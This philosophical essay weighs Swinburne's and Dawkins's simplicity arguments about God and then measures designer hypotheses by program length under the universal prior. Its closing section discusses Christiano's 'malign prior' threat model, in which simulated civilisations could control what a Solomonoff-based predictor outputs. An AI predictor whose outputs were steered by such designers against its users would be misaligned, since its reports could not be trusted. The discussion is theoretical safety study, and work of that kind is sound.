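Swinburne also appeals to the history of science. Medieval thinkers took light to travel infinitely fast, and Newton took gravity to act instantly, although a very high finite speed would have fitted their evidence about as well. Gwiazda answers that many people at the time rejected an infinite speed for light, and that those who accepted it may have been unwilling to contradict Aristotle or admit that they couldn't measure precisely. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Gwiazda on Swinburne Principle P* (2010), he also points out that physicists usually suspect an error when a theory gives an infinite density at the centre of a black hole.

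Miller replies with the example of the universe's age. Until the twentieth century, almost all scientists assumed that the universe had always existed. When the young physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested a finite age to the chemist Walther Nernst, Nernst told him that this was not science. Miller argues that the preference for an infinite age was reasonable given the evidence at the time, regardless of later discoveries. But those discoveries matter if simplicity is supposed to be evidence of truth. Light and gravity turned out to have a finite speed, and the universe seems to have a finite age. The best remaining example on Miller's list is the unlimited range of gravity and electromagnetism. This record is not good enough to justify strongly favoring infinite values.

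Gwiazda also argues that Swinburne treats zero, one and infinity as equally simple, so a god with exactly one unit of power should be as simple as an omnipotent one. Miller answers that such a weak god probably couldn't make a universe, and so would fit the evidence badly. This seems right. It's also unclear what one unit of power is, since we could make any finite amount of power equal exactly one by changing the unit.

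Gwiazda's second paper, *Richard Swinburne's argument to the simplicity of God via the infinite* (2009), concerns the restriction on God's knowledge. If unlimited knowledge is simple because it is unlimited, a God who doesn't know his own future choices seems to lose that advantage. Swinburne could say that God has as much knowledge as logic allows a free person, but Gwiazda notes that it is easy to invent logical constraints that leave a person with any chosen level of power. Swinburne (2009), in *How the divine properties fit together*, replies that the divine properties, if we define them the right way, all follow from a single one, "pure, limitless, intentional power".

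I think this reply succeeds if the derivation does, because a restriction that already follows from a hypothesis doesn't make it longer. Most of Gwiazda's invented constraints would have to be added separately, which would lengthen the hypothesis.

### Limited gods and exceptional protons

Mark Wynn, whom Miller quotes, raises a different problem. There is only one way to have every power, but endlessly many ways to lack some. So even if each limited god is less probable than the unlimited one, the combined probability of the limited gods may be higher.

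Miller answers with the example of protons, which have all had the same positive charge in every case checked so far. One hypothesis is that all protons have this charge, and another is that all but one do. Both predict our observations almost equally well, because the odd proton would probably be somewhere nobody has looked. The exception could be any one of an enormous number of protons, so the second hypothesis can be true in far more ways than the first. Yet scientists believe the first, and prefer it to all the hypotheses with one or more exceptions combined. Miller infers that a law without exceptions has a much higher prior probability, and that "God can do anything" has the same advantage over "God can do anything except scratch his left ear".

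An invented example shows how large the advantage has to be. Suppose there are 1,024 possible gods who each lack exactly one power. If each has a prior 5 bits lower than the unlimited God's, the odds are 32 to 1 that one of the limited gods exists rather than the unlimited one. If each has a prior 15 bits lower, the odds are 32 to 1 in favor of the unlimited God. The break-even point is 10 bits, because 2^10 is 1,024. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 protons, so if each exception were a single proton, it would have to lower the prior by more than about 266 bits.

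If scientists are right about protons, penalties of that size are sometimes reasonable. Their confidence may also rest partly on having found that other particles are uniform. Our experience of persons supports the opposite expectation, since every person we have met has many limits. Miller would say that exceptions to God's power need a reason and that any reason would be contrived. But human limits have ordinary reasons, such as having a body of a certain size.

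Miller compares an unlimited God only with limited ones, and says he is setting aside the other aspects of theism's simplicity. His argument doesn't show that an unlimited God is simpler than no God. It may even help the atheist, because "all protons have the same charge" is a bare regularity. If laws without exceptions have a high prior probability, an atheist can accept them with little loss of probability.

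### The coincidence of identical electrons

Dawkins and Swinburne have argued about something close to this for almost thirty years. In *Richard Swinburne's Is there a God?*, Dawkins (2003) attacks a popular version of Swinburne's case. The review first appeared in *The Sunday Times* in 1996, and the web page *Dawkins On Swinburne* (2015) reprints it in full. Swinburne thinks it would be an extraordinary coincidence for billions of electrons to have the same properties, and to keep them over time, unless a single cause made them do so. Dawkins finds this very odd. He thinks identical electrons are the simple case, and that electrons would need explaining if they all differed from one another.

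The two men repeated this disagreement in their 2023 debate, according to the transcript on Podchaser. Dawkins says that electrons behave alike because they are all the same kind of thing. Swinburne answers that if we define a kind by its powers, this only raises the question of why so many things have the same powers. He compares the electrons to a hoard of coins that all bear the same head, where nobody would try to explain each head separately.

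Swinburne is right that a definition explains nothing here, but the coincidence he describes arises only if the electrons' properties are independent of one another. Suppose each of 1,000 particles could have any of 16 charges. If the charges were independent, the chance that they all match would be 1 in 2^3,996. A God who wanted uniform particles would remove almost all of that improbability, and so would a bare regularity, "all particles of this sort have the same charge". Since both explain the match thousands of bits better than independent chance does, the coincidence doesn't help us choose between them.

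Swinburne doesn't accept the regularity as an equal rival. He thinks a law of nature only describes what each thing has the power and tendency to do, so a law about a billion electrons sums up a billion separate facts. He finds it implausible that laws are real things that govern what particles do, because they would have to exist in "a Platonic heaven" and influence ordinary objects from there. He says that his main argument would work on either view. But if laws do govern, one law can make all electrons alike just as one God can. If they don't, the regularity still takes only a few words to state, so it is simple when measured in bits, even though it is extravagant when measured by the number of things involved.

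### Keeping watch on every particle

Dawkins's best-known complaint in the review is that a God who monitors and controls every particle in the universe can't be simple, especially if he also attends to everyone's prayers at once. In the 2023 debate, he says such a God would have to hold all the electrons "in his little hands".

Swinburne replies that God takes up no space and has no parts, and that a simple thing can have a vast number of effects. According to Newton, a single particle attracts every other body in the universe, however far away, and every other body attracts it. In his 2010 paper, Swinburne compares the particle's effect on other bodies to God's power, and their effect on the particle to God's knowledge. If we could measure perfectly how several particles move, Newton's theory would let us work out where all the matter in the universe is. Yet in 1689 the theory was far more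 probable than any of its countless rivals that made the same predictions, because it was so simple.

Randal Rauser's *Is Christian atheist dialogue worthwhile?* (2013) includes a related point against Dawkins by the philosopher Anthony Kenny. Kenny says that an electric razor has a more complex structure than a cut-throat razor but less complex functions.

Both examples show that we can't judge how complex something is by counting what it does. But Newton's particle treats every body in the same way, according to one short formula. Kenny's razor has many uses because a person with a brain decides what to cut with it. God is supposed to do different things in different cases, for reasons. He may heal one patient and not another, and nobody else decides for him. So we should compare Newton's formula with whatever rule describes how God decides. Swinburne's rule is that God does what is best.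 It has fewer words than Newton's law, but we can't calculate anything from it until we know what is best.

### Simple statements and simple things

The discussion so far has mixed the question of whether "there is a God" is a simple hypothesis with the question of whether God is a simple thing. Langtry (2011), in *Swinburne on the Simplicity of Theism*, separates them with an example about animals. "There are horses" is a simpler hypothesis than "there are insects with such-and-such a genetic code", if the code is written out in full, yet any of those insects is simpler than any horse. So theism might be a simple hypothesis even if God is complex, or a complicated one even if God is simple.

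Dawkins mostly discusses the complexity of the thing a hypothesis posits, which he defines as the number of bits needed to describe it. Swinburne claims that both the hypothesis and the thing it posits are simple. He applies his criteria to the actual substances and properties in an explanation, and he calls God "a very simple substance". But the prior probability belongs to the hypothesis, so Plantinga's explorers could infer that someone had built the tractors without calculating how many bits it would take to describe the builder.

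Langtry doubts that Swinburne's criteria can measure the simplicity of a hypothesis, because we don't know which properties to count. "This tablet contains aspirin" mentions one property, but it follows that the tablet contains an acid and that it contains a drug. If we count everything that follows, theism becomes hugely complex. An omnipotent God has the power to prevent there being any tennis players or unicorns, so we would have to count being a tennis player and being a unicorn. Swinburne told Langtry that he does not count in this way. But if we count only the properties that a sentence mentions, the result depends on our vocabulary, since we can replace the single word "bachelor" with "unmarried adult male human".

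Langtry makes the same complaint about "pure, limitless, intentional power". Even if that property is simple, the hypothesis that something has it may not be. By Swinburne's rules, "something is cancerous" and "something is perfectly spherical" should be about equally simple, because each mentions one thing and one fairly visible property, but being cancerous seems far more complicated than being spherical. And if the short phrase really is equivalent to the long list of God's attributes, the length of the list may instead show that the property was never simple. Langtry concludes only that Swinburne's grounds for calling theism simple are weaker than Swinburne believes, not that theism is complex.

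His objection doesn't make every judgement of simplicity arbitrary. We can still say that Einstein's theory is simpler than the version that changes tomorrow, because the second contains all of the first and adds to it. Neither theism nor atheism contains the other in this way unless, as Smart argued, God's mind has to contain the laws of nature. When neither hypothesis contains the other, we need a fixed language to write them in before we can compare their simplicity, and Swinburne doesn't supply one.

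### What the simplest person would make

A hypothesis can also be short because it leaves things out. Suppose Anna says that a sealed envelope contains a 100-digit number. Her statement is brief and not very risky, but it gives any particular number a chance of only about 1 in 2^332. Ben says that the envelope contains the first 100 digits of pi, which is also brief but predicts every digit. If the envelope is found to contain those digits, Ben's hypothesis gains about 332 bits on Anna's.

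"There is an omnipotent person who does what is best" would be like Ben's statement if there were one morally best world for God to make, but Swinburne says that there usually isn't a best option. Uranus rotates in the opposite direction to most of the other planets, and he thinks it would have been just as good for God to make it rotate the same way. However many planets with living things God makes, it would be better to make one more, so there is no best number. In such cases God does something good, but we can't infer what from his goodness. On these details, theism is like Anna's statement.

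Swinburne can reply that he is trying to explain only very general facts, not the details: that there is a physical universe, that it follows simple laws, and that those laws lead to conscious human beings. He argues that God would have a reason to make humans because they can choose between good and evil, whereas God always chooses the good. To make such choices, humans need bodies and a world regular enough for them to foresee the effects of their actions. This is a real attempt to work out the designer's purpose without inferring it from the result.

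Swinburne (2011), in *Gwiazda on the Bayesian argument for God*, puts rough numbers on this argument in reply to a later paper by Gwiazda. He gives theism a prior probability of 0.01 and says that, if there is a God, the probability of a universe with these general features is about 1/2. He allows for three rival explanations, with priors of 0.0005, 0.00001 and a very small number, each of which would make the evidence certain. Most of the remaining probability, about 98%, belongs to the possibility that nothing exists, which the evidence rules out. On these figures, the probability that God exists, given the evidence, is about 91%.

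Swinburne offers the figures only as possible values. They make theism 20 times as probable as its best rival before the evidence, a lead of 4.3 bits, and theism then loses one bit because it fits the evidence less well than that rival does. The result is very sensitive to the probability of this sort of universe if there is a God. Lowering that probability from 1/2 to 1/1,024, with the other figures unchanged, reduces the probability of God from 91% to about 2%.

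It is hard to say which figure is closer to the truth. In the 2023 debate, Swinburne says that God would probably make humans and might also make many other good things. If more good things are always better, a generous God might make many kinds of creatures, including humans, so 1/2 could be too low. But God might also prefer free creatures who could do one another much less harm, or creatures whose choices mattered without any need for bodies or physical laws. Swinburne has answers to some of these suggestions, especially about suffering, but each answer relies on further claims about what is good. Even if those claims are necessary truths, as he believes, we are uncertain about them, and that uncertainty lowers the probability we should give to this kind of universe on theism. We could remove the uncertainty by adding to the hypothesis that God particularly wants embodied creatures who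 can hurt and help each other, but the longer hypothesis would have a lower prior probability.

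## Thor, Maxwell's equations and the length of a program

Langtry's objection leaves Swinburne without a fixed language in which to compare theism with atheism. Computer science can supply one. If we write each hypothesis as a program that produces the evidence, we can measure its length in bits, and C, the complexity the designer adds, becomes the difference between the two lengths.

### Description length and the universal prior

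Choose a computer to serve as the reference machine, and write U(p) for what it prints when it runs the program p. The machine has to be universal, meaning that it can imitate any other computer if someone gives it a suitable program. Write |p| for the length of p in bits. The description length of a string x is then the length of the shortest program that prints it:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

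A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very small description length, because "print 01 half a million times" produces them. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a description length of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than list them.

Conditional description length counts only the extra bits that the machine needs when it already has something else, y, to work with. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the standard definition:

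K(x | y) = min { |p| : U(p, y) = x }.

If y is a record of the million coin flips and x is a copy of that record, K(x) is about a million bits, but K(x | y) is the few bits needed to encode "print y".

The universal prior turns lengths into probabilities. Imagine feeding the machine random coin flips instead of a program that somebody wrote. The chance that the flips spell out a particular program p is 2^(−|p|), so each extra bit halves it. Adding up these chances for every program that prints x gives a formula that appears in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025):

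m(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p with U(p) = x.

These weights can serve as probabilities only if they add up to no more than 1. There are 2^n strings of n bits, each with a weight of 2^(−n). If every string were a program, the programs of each length would have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. Solomonoff's successors therefore allow only prefix-free sets of programs, in which no program is the beginning of another. If 0 is a program, 01 cannot be one, because the machine stops reading as soon as it has a complete program. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix-free set, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Each program's weight is the chance that an endless run of coin flips begins with it. Since a run can begin with at most one program from a prefix-free set, the weights cannot add up to more than 1.

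The shortest program matters most, since a standard theorem shows that m(x) is within a constant factor of 2^(−K(x)). *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls the resulting distribution "a rigorous form of Occam's razor". To make a prediction, we keep every program whose output agrees with the data so far and count what each prints next according to that program's weight.

### Thor against Maxwell's equations

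In his 2007 essay *Occam's Razor*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that Thor is not a simple explanation of lightning by this measure. The Norse explain a lightning strike by saying that a powerful agent was angry, which is short because speaker and listener both know what anger is. We could shorten any explanation to the word "Fnord", but that would not make it simpler. We would first have to tell the listener what "Fnord" stands for. Anger seems simple to people because they can't see the brain circuits that produce it, and Maxwell's equations seem hard because nobody has a built-in vocabulary for calculus.

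A computer has no built-in vocabulary for either Thor or Maxwell's equations. To simulate the equations, a programmer can divide space into small cells, store the electric and magnetic fields in each cell, and keep updating every cell from its neighbours. This program fits on a page or two. Nobody knows how to write a program for a mind with Thor's temper, but a program that simulated a human brain would be enormously longer. Yudkowsky concludes that Thor is the more complex hypothesis, even though he is easier to talk about.

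A program that used Maxwell's equations to predict a particular lightning flash would also need a description of the air, the ice crystals that carry the charge, and the weather that morning. A program that included Thor would need most of this too. The same page of equations also covers compass needles, radio and light, which Thor's moods don't help predict.

### A witch in a two-part message

Yudkowsky also discusses the novelist Robert Heinlein's remark that the simplest explanation is always "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it." Suppose someone uses the witch to explain the sequence 0101010101. To test that explanation, imagine sending the sequence to a friend in a two-part message. The first part states a hypothesis, and the second gives whatever the hypothesis doesn't determine about the sequence. The best hypothesis is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

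Here is an invented codebook for two friends who both know that the sequence has ten digits. The codeword 0 means "here are all the digits", 10 means "one pair of digits repeats, and here it is", and 110 means "a witch did what the rest of this message describes".

| Hypothesis | First part | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0 | 0101010101 | 11 bits |
| A pair repeats | 10 | 01 | 4 bits |
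| A witch did it | 110 0 | 0101010101 | 14 bits |
| A witch who repeats pairs did it | 110 10 | 01 | 7 bits |

Counting a witch as only three bits favors the witch hypothesis, since the friends would need far more bits if they had to explain what a witch was. Even so, including "a witch did it" makes the message longer than having no hypothesis, because it doesn't indicate which digits she would choose.

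Some readers of the essay replied that a witch might well prefer neat sequences to messy ones. The last row of the table covers this case. The neat witch beats "no pattern" by four bits, or 16 to 1, but loses to the plain repetition by three bits, or 8 to 1. The saving comes entirely from the repetition, so deleting the witch loses none of it. The row of stones on the beach gave the same result when we compared the hypothesis that a person laid them with the hypothesis of a bare regularity.

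A designer can still be worth including if describing her once shortens the descriptions of many other things. Suppose 100 strange events in a village take 20 bits each to describe, but only 5 bits each once we know the habits of the lady down the street. Knowing her habits saves 1,500 bits in total, so she belongs in the best explanation if describing her and her habits takes fewer than 1,500 bits. Whether it does depends on how much we have already described.

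### A second mind costs less than the first

On LessWrong, the online forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, a user called cousin_it came to doubt the argument against Thor. Anyone who considers Thor has already observed at least one humanlike brain, their own, so describing another should not take many more bits. If a vase is lying on the floor, we can compare "the wind did it" with "a person did it" without penalising the second hypothesis because human brains are complicated. According to cousin_it, Thor's supernatural powers are the part that takes many more bits, because nobody has seen anything like them. Other readers had raised much the same objection in comments on the original essay, arguing that the Norse knew plenty of angry people, so their model of the world had to include angry agents whatever they believed about lightning.

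Another example from the same discussion is a prehistoric tribe that sees a fire in the distance. The tribe might reasonably doubt that a person lit the fire, because few people live nearby or because the tribe has never seen anyone start one. But it would be a mistake to doubt it on the grounds that human brains are more complicated than other things that start fires.

This objection is about conditional description length, which can make a large difference, as an invented example shows. Suppose a mind takes 1,000,000 bits to describe from nothing. Once a model of the world contains people, saying that one of them is responsible takes only 30 bits, enough to pick out one person in a billion. Suppose also that the designer hypothesis fits the evidence 50 bits better than its rival, and that a power nobody has ever observed takes another 500 bits to describe.

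| Designer | Cost | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| A mind, described from nothing | 1,000,000 bits | −999,950 bits |
| A person, in a model that already contains people | 30 bits | 20 bits |
| A person who throws lightning, in the same model | 530 bits | −480 bits |

When the model already includes people, the ordinary-person hypothesis is favored by about a million to 1. The rival hypothesis must also include the description of people, so that description cancels out. Plantinga's explorers already had people in their model when they found the tractors. The Thor hypothesis loses in the last row only because of the lightning.

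To find out how far the two views differ, one participant asked how ancient people should have explained the regular motion of the planets. They could have supposed that a mindless, invisible force moved the planets, like whatever makes hot food cool down, or that an intelligent being moved them, as a cook moves food. If we have to describe everything from scratch, the mindless force has a huge advantage. If cousin_it is right, each explanation extends something familiar, and neither starts far ahead. The ancients would still have had some reason to prefer the force, though not because cooks are complex. Food cools in much the same way every evening, while no cook is as regular as the planets, so the force fits the motion better.

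### A mind in the laws and a mind that the laws produce

Critics of cousin_it replied that physicists' equations contain no description of brains. Brains follow from the equations under certain conditions, so a program for physics can be short even though its output contains very complicated things. A neighbour called Bob is one of those things, so blaming him for a noise on the roof at every full moon adds very little to the program's length. But if Thor is supposed to explain electricity itself, the program has to specify him directly rather than just produce him in its output.

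cousin_it replied that the equations of nature probably don't include a humanlike mind, but the objection had been about lightning as "a bunch of light and noise", which a humanlike creature might cause. So the two sides were partly discussing different gods. A Thor with parents and a hammer, as in the myths, is like Bob with extraordinary powers. A Thor whose will replaces the laws of electricity cannot share Bob's description, because Bob's brain runs on electricity, and there are no people to copy until those laws hold. The rival program contains laws that lead to people but no separate description of a mind, so nothing in it offsets the million bits needed for Thor's.

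The universal prior weights a hypothesis about the whole world by the length of the program that would generate that world. Gage points out that we already know of minds, which lets us state the designer hypothesis briefly, but this familiarity doesn't shorten a program that has to start with a mind.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Thor would also need to want charged objects to behave exactly as Maxwell's equations describe. A program that simulates Thor and prints everything he does to charged objects is itself a program for the behaviour of charged objects, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour.

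This gives a precise version of Dawkins's premise that a designer must be at least as complex as what it designs. If a program runs a designer and prints only the design, its length is at least the design's description length. The premise holds in this form, but it doesn't establish everything Dawkins wanted, because something that looks very intricate, like Smart's Mandelbrot set, may have a short description. In that case, the premise doesn't rule out a designer with a short description too.

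### If intelligence has a short recipe

Yudkowsky compares Maxwell's equations with "an intelligent emotional mind like Thor", and a reader pointed out that much depends on the word "emotional". Anger may take many bits to specify because it came from a long evolutionary history, but intelligence on its own might have a short mathematical description. If so, the universal prior might make an unemotional designer quite probable, perhaps even more probable than present-day physics, with its long list of particles.

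One candidate is the designer discussed in connection with Dawkins, a designer who searches the possible worlds for one that meets a given standard. Suppose, with invented figures, that it takes 1,000 bits to specify the search, 500 to specify the standard and 10,000 to specify the known laws of physics. The designer hypothesis then starts with an advantage of 8,500 bits.

The designer keeps that advantage only if the search ends at a world with our physics. If it does, physicists have missed a 1,500-bit description of their own laws, and this description happens to include a designer. If the standard has to mention those laws to get the right result, most of the 10,000 bits come back. Nobody has suggested a short standard that would select our laws of physics. Other readers expected the shortest programs for gods to be longer than the shortest programs for physics, though not necessarily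 "enormously" longer, and added that the evidence rules out many of the simplest gods. (A short program could also produce designers without containing a recipe for one, by running simple laws until some evolved.)

### A person who knows every truth

By Swinburne's measure, the simplest person has unlimited power and therefore knows every necessary truth. Measuring simplicity by program length supports his view of power, as in the example of the god who could lift any weight. Knowledge is different, because the program must be able to produce whatever the person knows.

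The truths of mathematics include facts about which programs eventually stop and which run forever. Suppose a program H could always tell. Then somebody could write another program, D, that runs H to find out whether D itself will stop and then does the opposite. H would be wrong about D, so no such H can exist. Alan Turing published an argument of this kind in 1936. The universal prior therefore contains no program for a person who knows all truths, so it can't assign that person even a low probability.

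A person with more limited knowledge can have a program, but the program gets longer as the knowledge grows. If we know how many programs of up to 1,000 bits ever stop, we can work out which ones do by running them all side by side until that many have stopped. The rest never will. The number takes about 1,000 bits to write down, and no much shorter program can do the same job. For programs of up to 2,000 bits, the number takes about 2,000 bits. Here, raising the limit makes the person more complex and removing it leaves no program at all, which is the reverse of what Swinburne says about limits.

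A theist can object that a hypothesis may state that God knows everything without listing what he knows, just as a theory can state that space is infinite without being infinitely long. This is a good defence of theism as a statement in English, and it also raises a doubt about the universal prior. Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* illustrates the doubt with an alien who claims to have a device that decides the truth of any statement in some rich logical language. According to a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, nobody can define truth for such a language within the language itself. So even if we extended the prior to cover every description in that language, it would give the alien's claim a probability of zero. Wei Dai thinks that we would give it a small but positive probability. If we should do so, an atheist can't count the missing program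 as evidence against an omniscient God, because the prior excluded such a God before anyone looked at the evidence.

Another LessWrong post, *solomonoff induction and belief in god*, links to an article arguing that the prior can accommodate a personal God if some machine could compute everything he does and thinks. Such a God cannot know all the truths that Swinburne's God knows. A commenter objects that this God is also unnecessary, since a program that ran every possible program would produce our universe anyway. That program is very short, but as with Collins's appeal to all possible worlds, we then need the bits we saved to specify which item in the output is our universe.

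### The choice of reference machine

All these lengths depend on the reference machine. The invariance theorem limits how much they can depend on it. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

Any program for V will run on U if we put an interpreter for V in front of it. So a string's shortest program on U can be longer than its shortest program on V by at most the length of the interpreter, and the same holds with U and V swapped. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) sketches the proof and adds that conditional description length obeys a similar rule with a different constant. Even the 30 bits for a designer in a world of people would therefore change with the machine.

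Because the constant is the same for every string, it matters less as the evidence grows. But it can be very large. Suppose Norse engineers build a computer with a ten-bit instruction that runs an angry mind. Thor's mind takes ten bits on their machine and a million on an ordinary one. The theorem still holds, because an ordinary machine's interpreter for the Norse computer must contain the angry mind and is therefore about a million bits long. The constant is then as large as the penalty the two sides are arguing about.

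Every language makes some hypotheses shorter to state than others. A comment on Wei Dai's post says that English favours "agenty mind-stuff", Turing machines (the simple abstract computers that theorists use) favour patterns on a grid, and some other language would favour continuous mathematics. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay defended measuring length in ordinary human languages. The reader argued that the Norse language reflected its speakers' world, which was full of people and animals that made things happen, and that the Norse would have done badly if they had judged everything by Turing machines. On this view, the problem with the Thor theory is that it failed when people investigated lightning.

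A machine with people built into it works much like an ordinary machine that receives a description of people as extra information. The Norse computer and cousin_it's argument therefore shorten the program for Thor's mind by a similar amount. But cousin_it can justify the shorter program by pointing to actual people, whereas the Norse computer's engineers could have built in dragons just as easily.

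Defenders of the universal prior also turn to background knowledge. Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) accepts that the constants may make the prior worse than other methods at predicting short sequences, and recommends taking previous knowledge into account. As with Plantinga's tractors, such knowledge helps with vases and distant fires but much less with a designer of the laws of nature.

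### Sterkenburg on Occam's razor

The choice of machine would be less of a worry if mathematicians had proved that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. Solomonoff proved that his predictors, which prefer simple continuations of the data, are reliable. Some supporters of the universal prior suggest that this is something like such a proof, since a preference for simplicity seems to lead to the truth. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that the proof's conclusion only restates what its users already assumed.

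The theorem limits a predictor's total expected error. If the process that generates the data has a weight of W in the prior, the expected error over all predictions, however many there are, is at most log₂(1/W) bits. For a process with a weight of 2^(−1,000,000), the limit is a million bits, which is large but finite, so the predictions must eventually become accurate. The same limit applies to anyone who uses Bayes' theorem and gives the true process a weight of W, whatever their reason. Someone who gave Thor extra weight because they liked him would have the same guarantee. The predictions become reliable because the prior doesn't rule out the true process, whether or not it gives simpler processes more weight.

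Sterkenburg supports this with a theorem that Wood, Sunehag and Hutter published in 2013. They proved that varying the reference machine in Solomonoff's formula gives the same family of predictors as taking all the computable hypotheses and varying their weights, where both the hypotheses and the weights are computable in a slightly loose sense. So choosing a machine amounts to choosing how much to believe each hypothesis in advance. All the predictors rely on the assumption that the data come from a computable process, and Solomonoff's theorem shows that they do well if that assumption is true. The same assumption also rules out a person who knows every truth.

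A newer chapter by Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains why the invariance theorem gives limited reassurance. If we choose two machines and then collect more and more data, the difference between their description lengths, divided by the amount of data, shrinks towards zero. But if we choose the machines after we have the data, the difference can be "literally anything". Arguments about a cosmic designer are more like the second case, because both sides already have most of the evidence they will ever have, and each can look for a machine that suits its own conclusion.

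Nobody can compute the universal prior either, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Its supporters treat it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. Sterkenburg replies that any computable method counts as an approximation if we choose the machine to suit it, so the advice to approximate the ideal rules out no computable method. He also cites Neth's argument that supporters face a dilemma. They say that different machines lead to the same predictions in the long run, and that computable approximations can stand in for the ideal, but two such approximations need not agree even in the long run.

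Given this criticism, the figure of a million bits for Thor carries little weight on its own. It holds for some machines and not for others, and a theist who prefers a machine with a short code for minds has not made a mathematical mistake. Everyone has to favour short hypotheses to some extent, because at most 1,000 competing hypotheses can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, so all but a few of the infinitely many long ones must have less. But this doesn't determine which of two particular hypotheses, such as Thor and Maxwell's equations, is more probable.

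The verdict on the witch is harder to overturn, because in any language where she is an optional extra, deleting her leaves a shorter program that prints the same digits. Only a machine with witches built into its basic instructions would reverse the result. The argument that Thor's program can't be shorter than the shortest description of electricity uses only the definition of description length, so it holds on every machine. But on a machine with Thor built into its basic instructions, the shortest description of electricity might be Thor's program.

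An actual learner has biases that we can study, so we don't have to settle which machine is the natural one. Mingard and colleagues' *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) looks at neural networks, the kind of system behind most modern AI. When the researchers set a network's adjustable numbers at random, it was much more likely to compute functions that a standard compression method could describe briefly. They see a "qualitative similarity" to Solomonoff's method. Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison explains much, and thinks it more useful to ask which patterns a network favours and what kinds of data suit them. How complex a designer hypothesis is for such a system would then depend on those biases and on what the system had already learned about agents.

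## Simulating civilisations inside the universal prior

A program that contains Thor has to describe his mind, but a program can also produce minds without describing them, by running simple laws for long enough that some evolve. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano used this to argue that the universal prior, which weights programs by their length, favours designers more than one would expect. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on LessWrong, lists ten posts on such arguments from 2018 to 2025. The posts call the prior "malign" because these designers' aims might conflict with those of the people who rely on it.

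### A roundabout way to print the data

Christiano imagines a predictor that receives a stream of digits from a camera and uses the universal prior to predict the next ones. The obvious program for those digits simulates the laws of physics from the beginning of the universe, finds the camera and prints what it records. The laws may be short, but a camera is not a natural thing to pick out of a universe. The program has to specify the Earth among all the planets, one device on it, and the rule by which that device turns light into digits.

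His alternative goes like this:

1. A very short program can run a large universe with regular laws.
2. If it runs for long enough, creatures with preferences may evolve there, and the program is no longer than before.
3. They may spread, and learn to simulate other possible universes, including ours.
4. Some of them may have a reason to reproduce the data that our camera records.
5. A program that runs their universe and reads off that data therefore prints the same digits as the obvious program.
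6. If it is also shorter, the universal prior gives it more weight.

Even if the fourth step is unlikely, it adds only a small penalty in bits. If one such civilisation in 1,000 took it, the hypothesis would lose only 10 bits. Christiano guesses that a Turing machine with two to four internal states could run a universe rich enough for life. A four-state machine with two tape symbols takes about 35 bits to specify. He suggests that programs whose output is controlled by such creatures may make up more than one in a million or one in a billion, by weight, of the programs that do anything interesting. That would be a penalty of at most 20 or 30 bits.

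Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, uses a programming example to explain why an indirect program might be shorter than a direct one. In the example, programmers use a version of the language Python that makes them type every letter of a command ten times, except inside quotation marks. A program of 1,000 letters would take 10,000 letters to write directly. But Python's "exec" command runs any text it receives as a program, so a programmer could type "exec" the long way, put everything else in quotation marks, and need only about 1,040 letters. Similarly, the shortest program that outputs our camera's data might do so by simulating another civilisation's universe.

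These designers differ from Thor both in their complexity and in how much they improve the fit to the data. A perfect simulation of our world makes the same predictions as physics alone, so the designer hypothesis fits the data no better. Which of the two is more probable therefore depends only on which program is shorter.

### Laws, starting conditions and a pointer

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes a comparison of the two lengths by Wei Dai. To keep it simple, Wei Dai gives both universes the same laws and assumes that nothing in either is random. The two programs then have these lengths:

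without designers: K(P) + K(I | P) + K(L | …)

with designers: K(P) + K(I′ | P) + K(L′ | …)

P is the laws of physics. I is the starting conditions of our universe, such as how matter was distributed, and I′ is those of the designers' universe. L is a pointer, a set of directions for finding our planet in our universe, and L′ is a pointer to a simulation of our planet in theirs. The bars mark conditional description lengths, and the dots stand for everything described so far.

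The laws cancel. That leaves the designer's extra cost as

C = [K(I′ | P) − K(I | P)] + [K(L′ | …) − K(L | …)].

The sum has no term for the designers' minds, their computers or their reasons for running simulations, because these all follow from the laws and the starting conditions. It therefore includes nothing like the million bits we supposed for Thor. There is also no obvious reason why starting conditions that lead to designers should take more bits to specify than ones that lead to us, since both lead to a civilisation with computers.

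The second bracket is harder to judge. Wei Dai supposes that the designers run a trillion simulations of our planet and that each is about as easy to find in their universe as the real planet is in ours. Together, the simulations would have a trillion times the weight of the original, an advantage of about 40 bits. If only one civilisation in 1,000 did this, the advantage would fall to about 30 bits.

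But all trillion simulations are of the same planet. If the designers simulated a trillion different planets once each, only one simulation would print our data, and the 40 bits would disappear. Wei Dai recognises that civilisations like ours must be fairly likely to run such simulations. Those civilisations would also have to simulate a planet like ours repeatedly, out of all the planets the laws could produce.

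### What the designers get for free

Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument, partly because the designers' program has to specify our planet too. He also thought reasoning with the universal prior was simply correct, so if the prior gave a high probability to our being in a simulation, we should too. He says conversations at a conference, especially with Sam Eisenstat, changed his mind "somewhat".

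We know that anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it, but the universal prior doesn't include that knowledge. Under the prior, the data might record conditions inside a star or a random cloud of dust. A program without designers therefore needs extra bits to pick out a sensor attached to a robot or a brain. Designers who were interested only in places where somebody makes decisions would simulate only those places, so a pointer to one of their simulations would not have to specify that somebody lives there.

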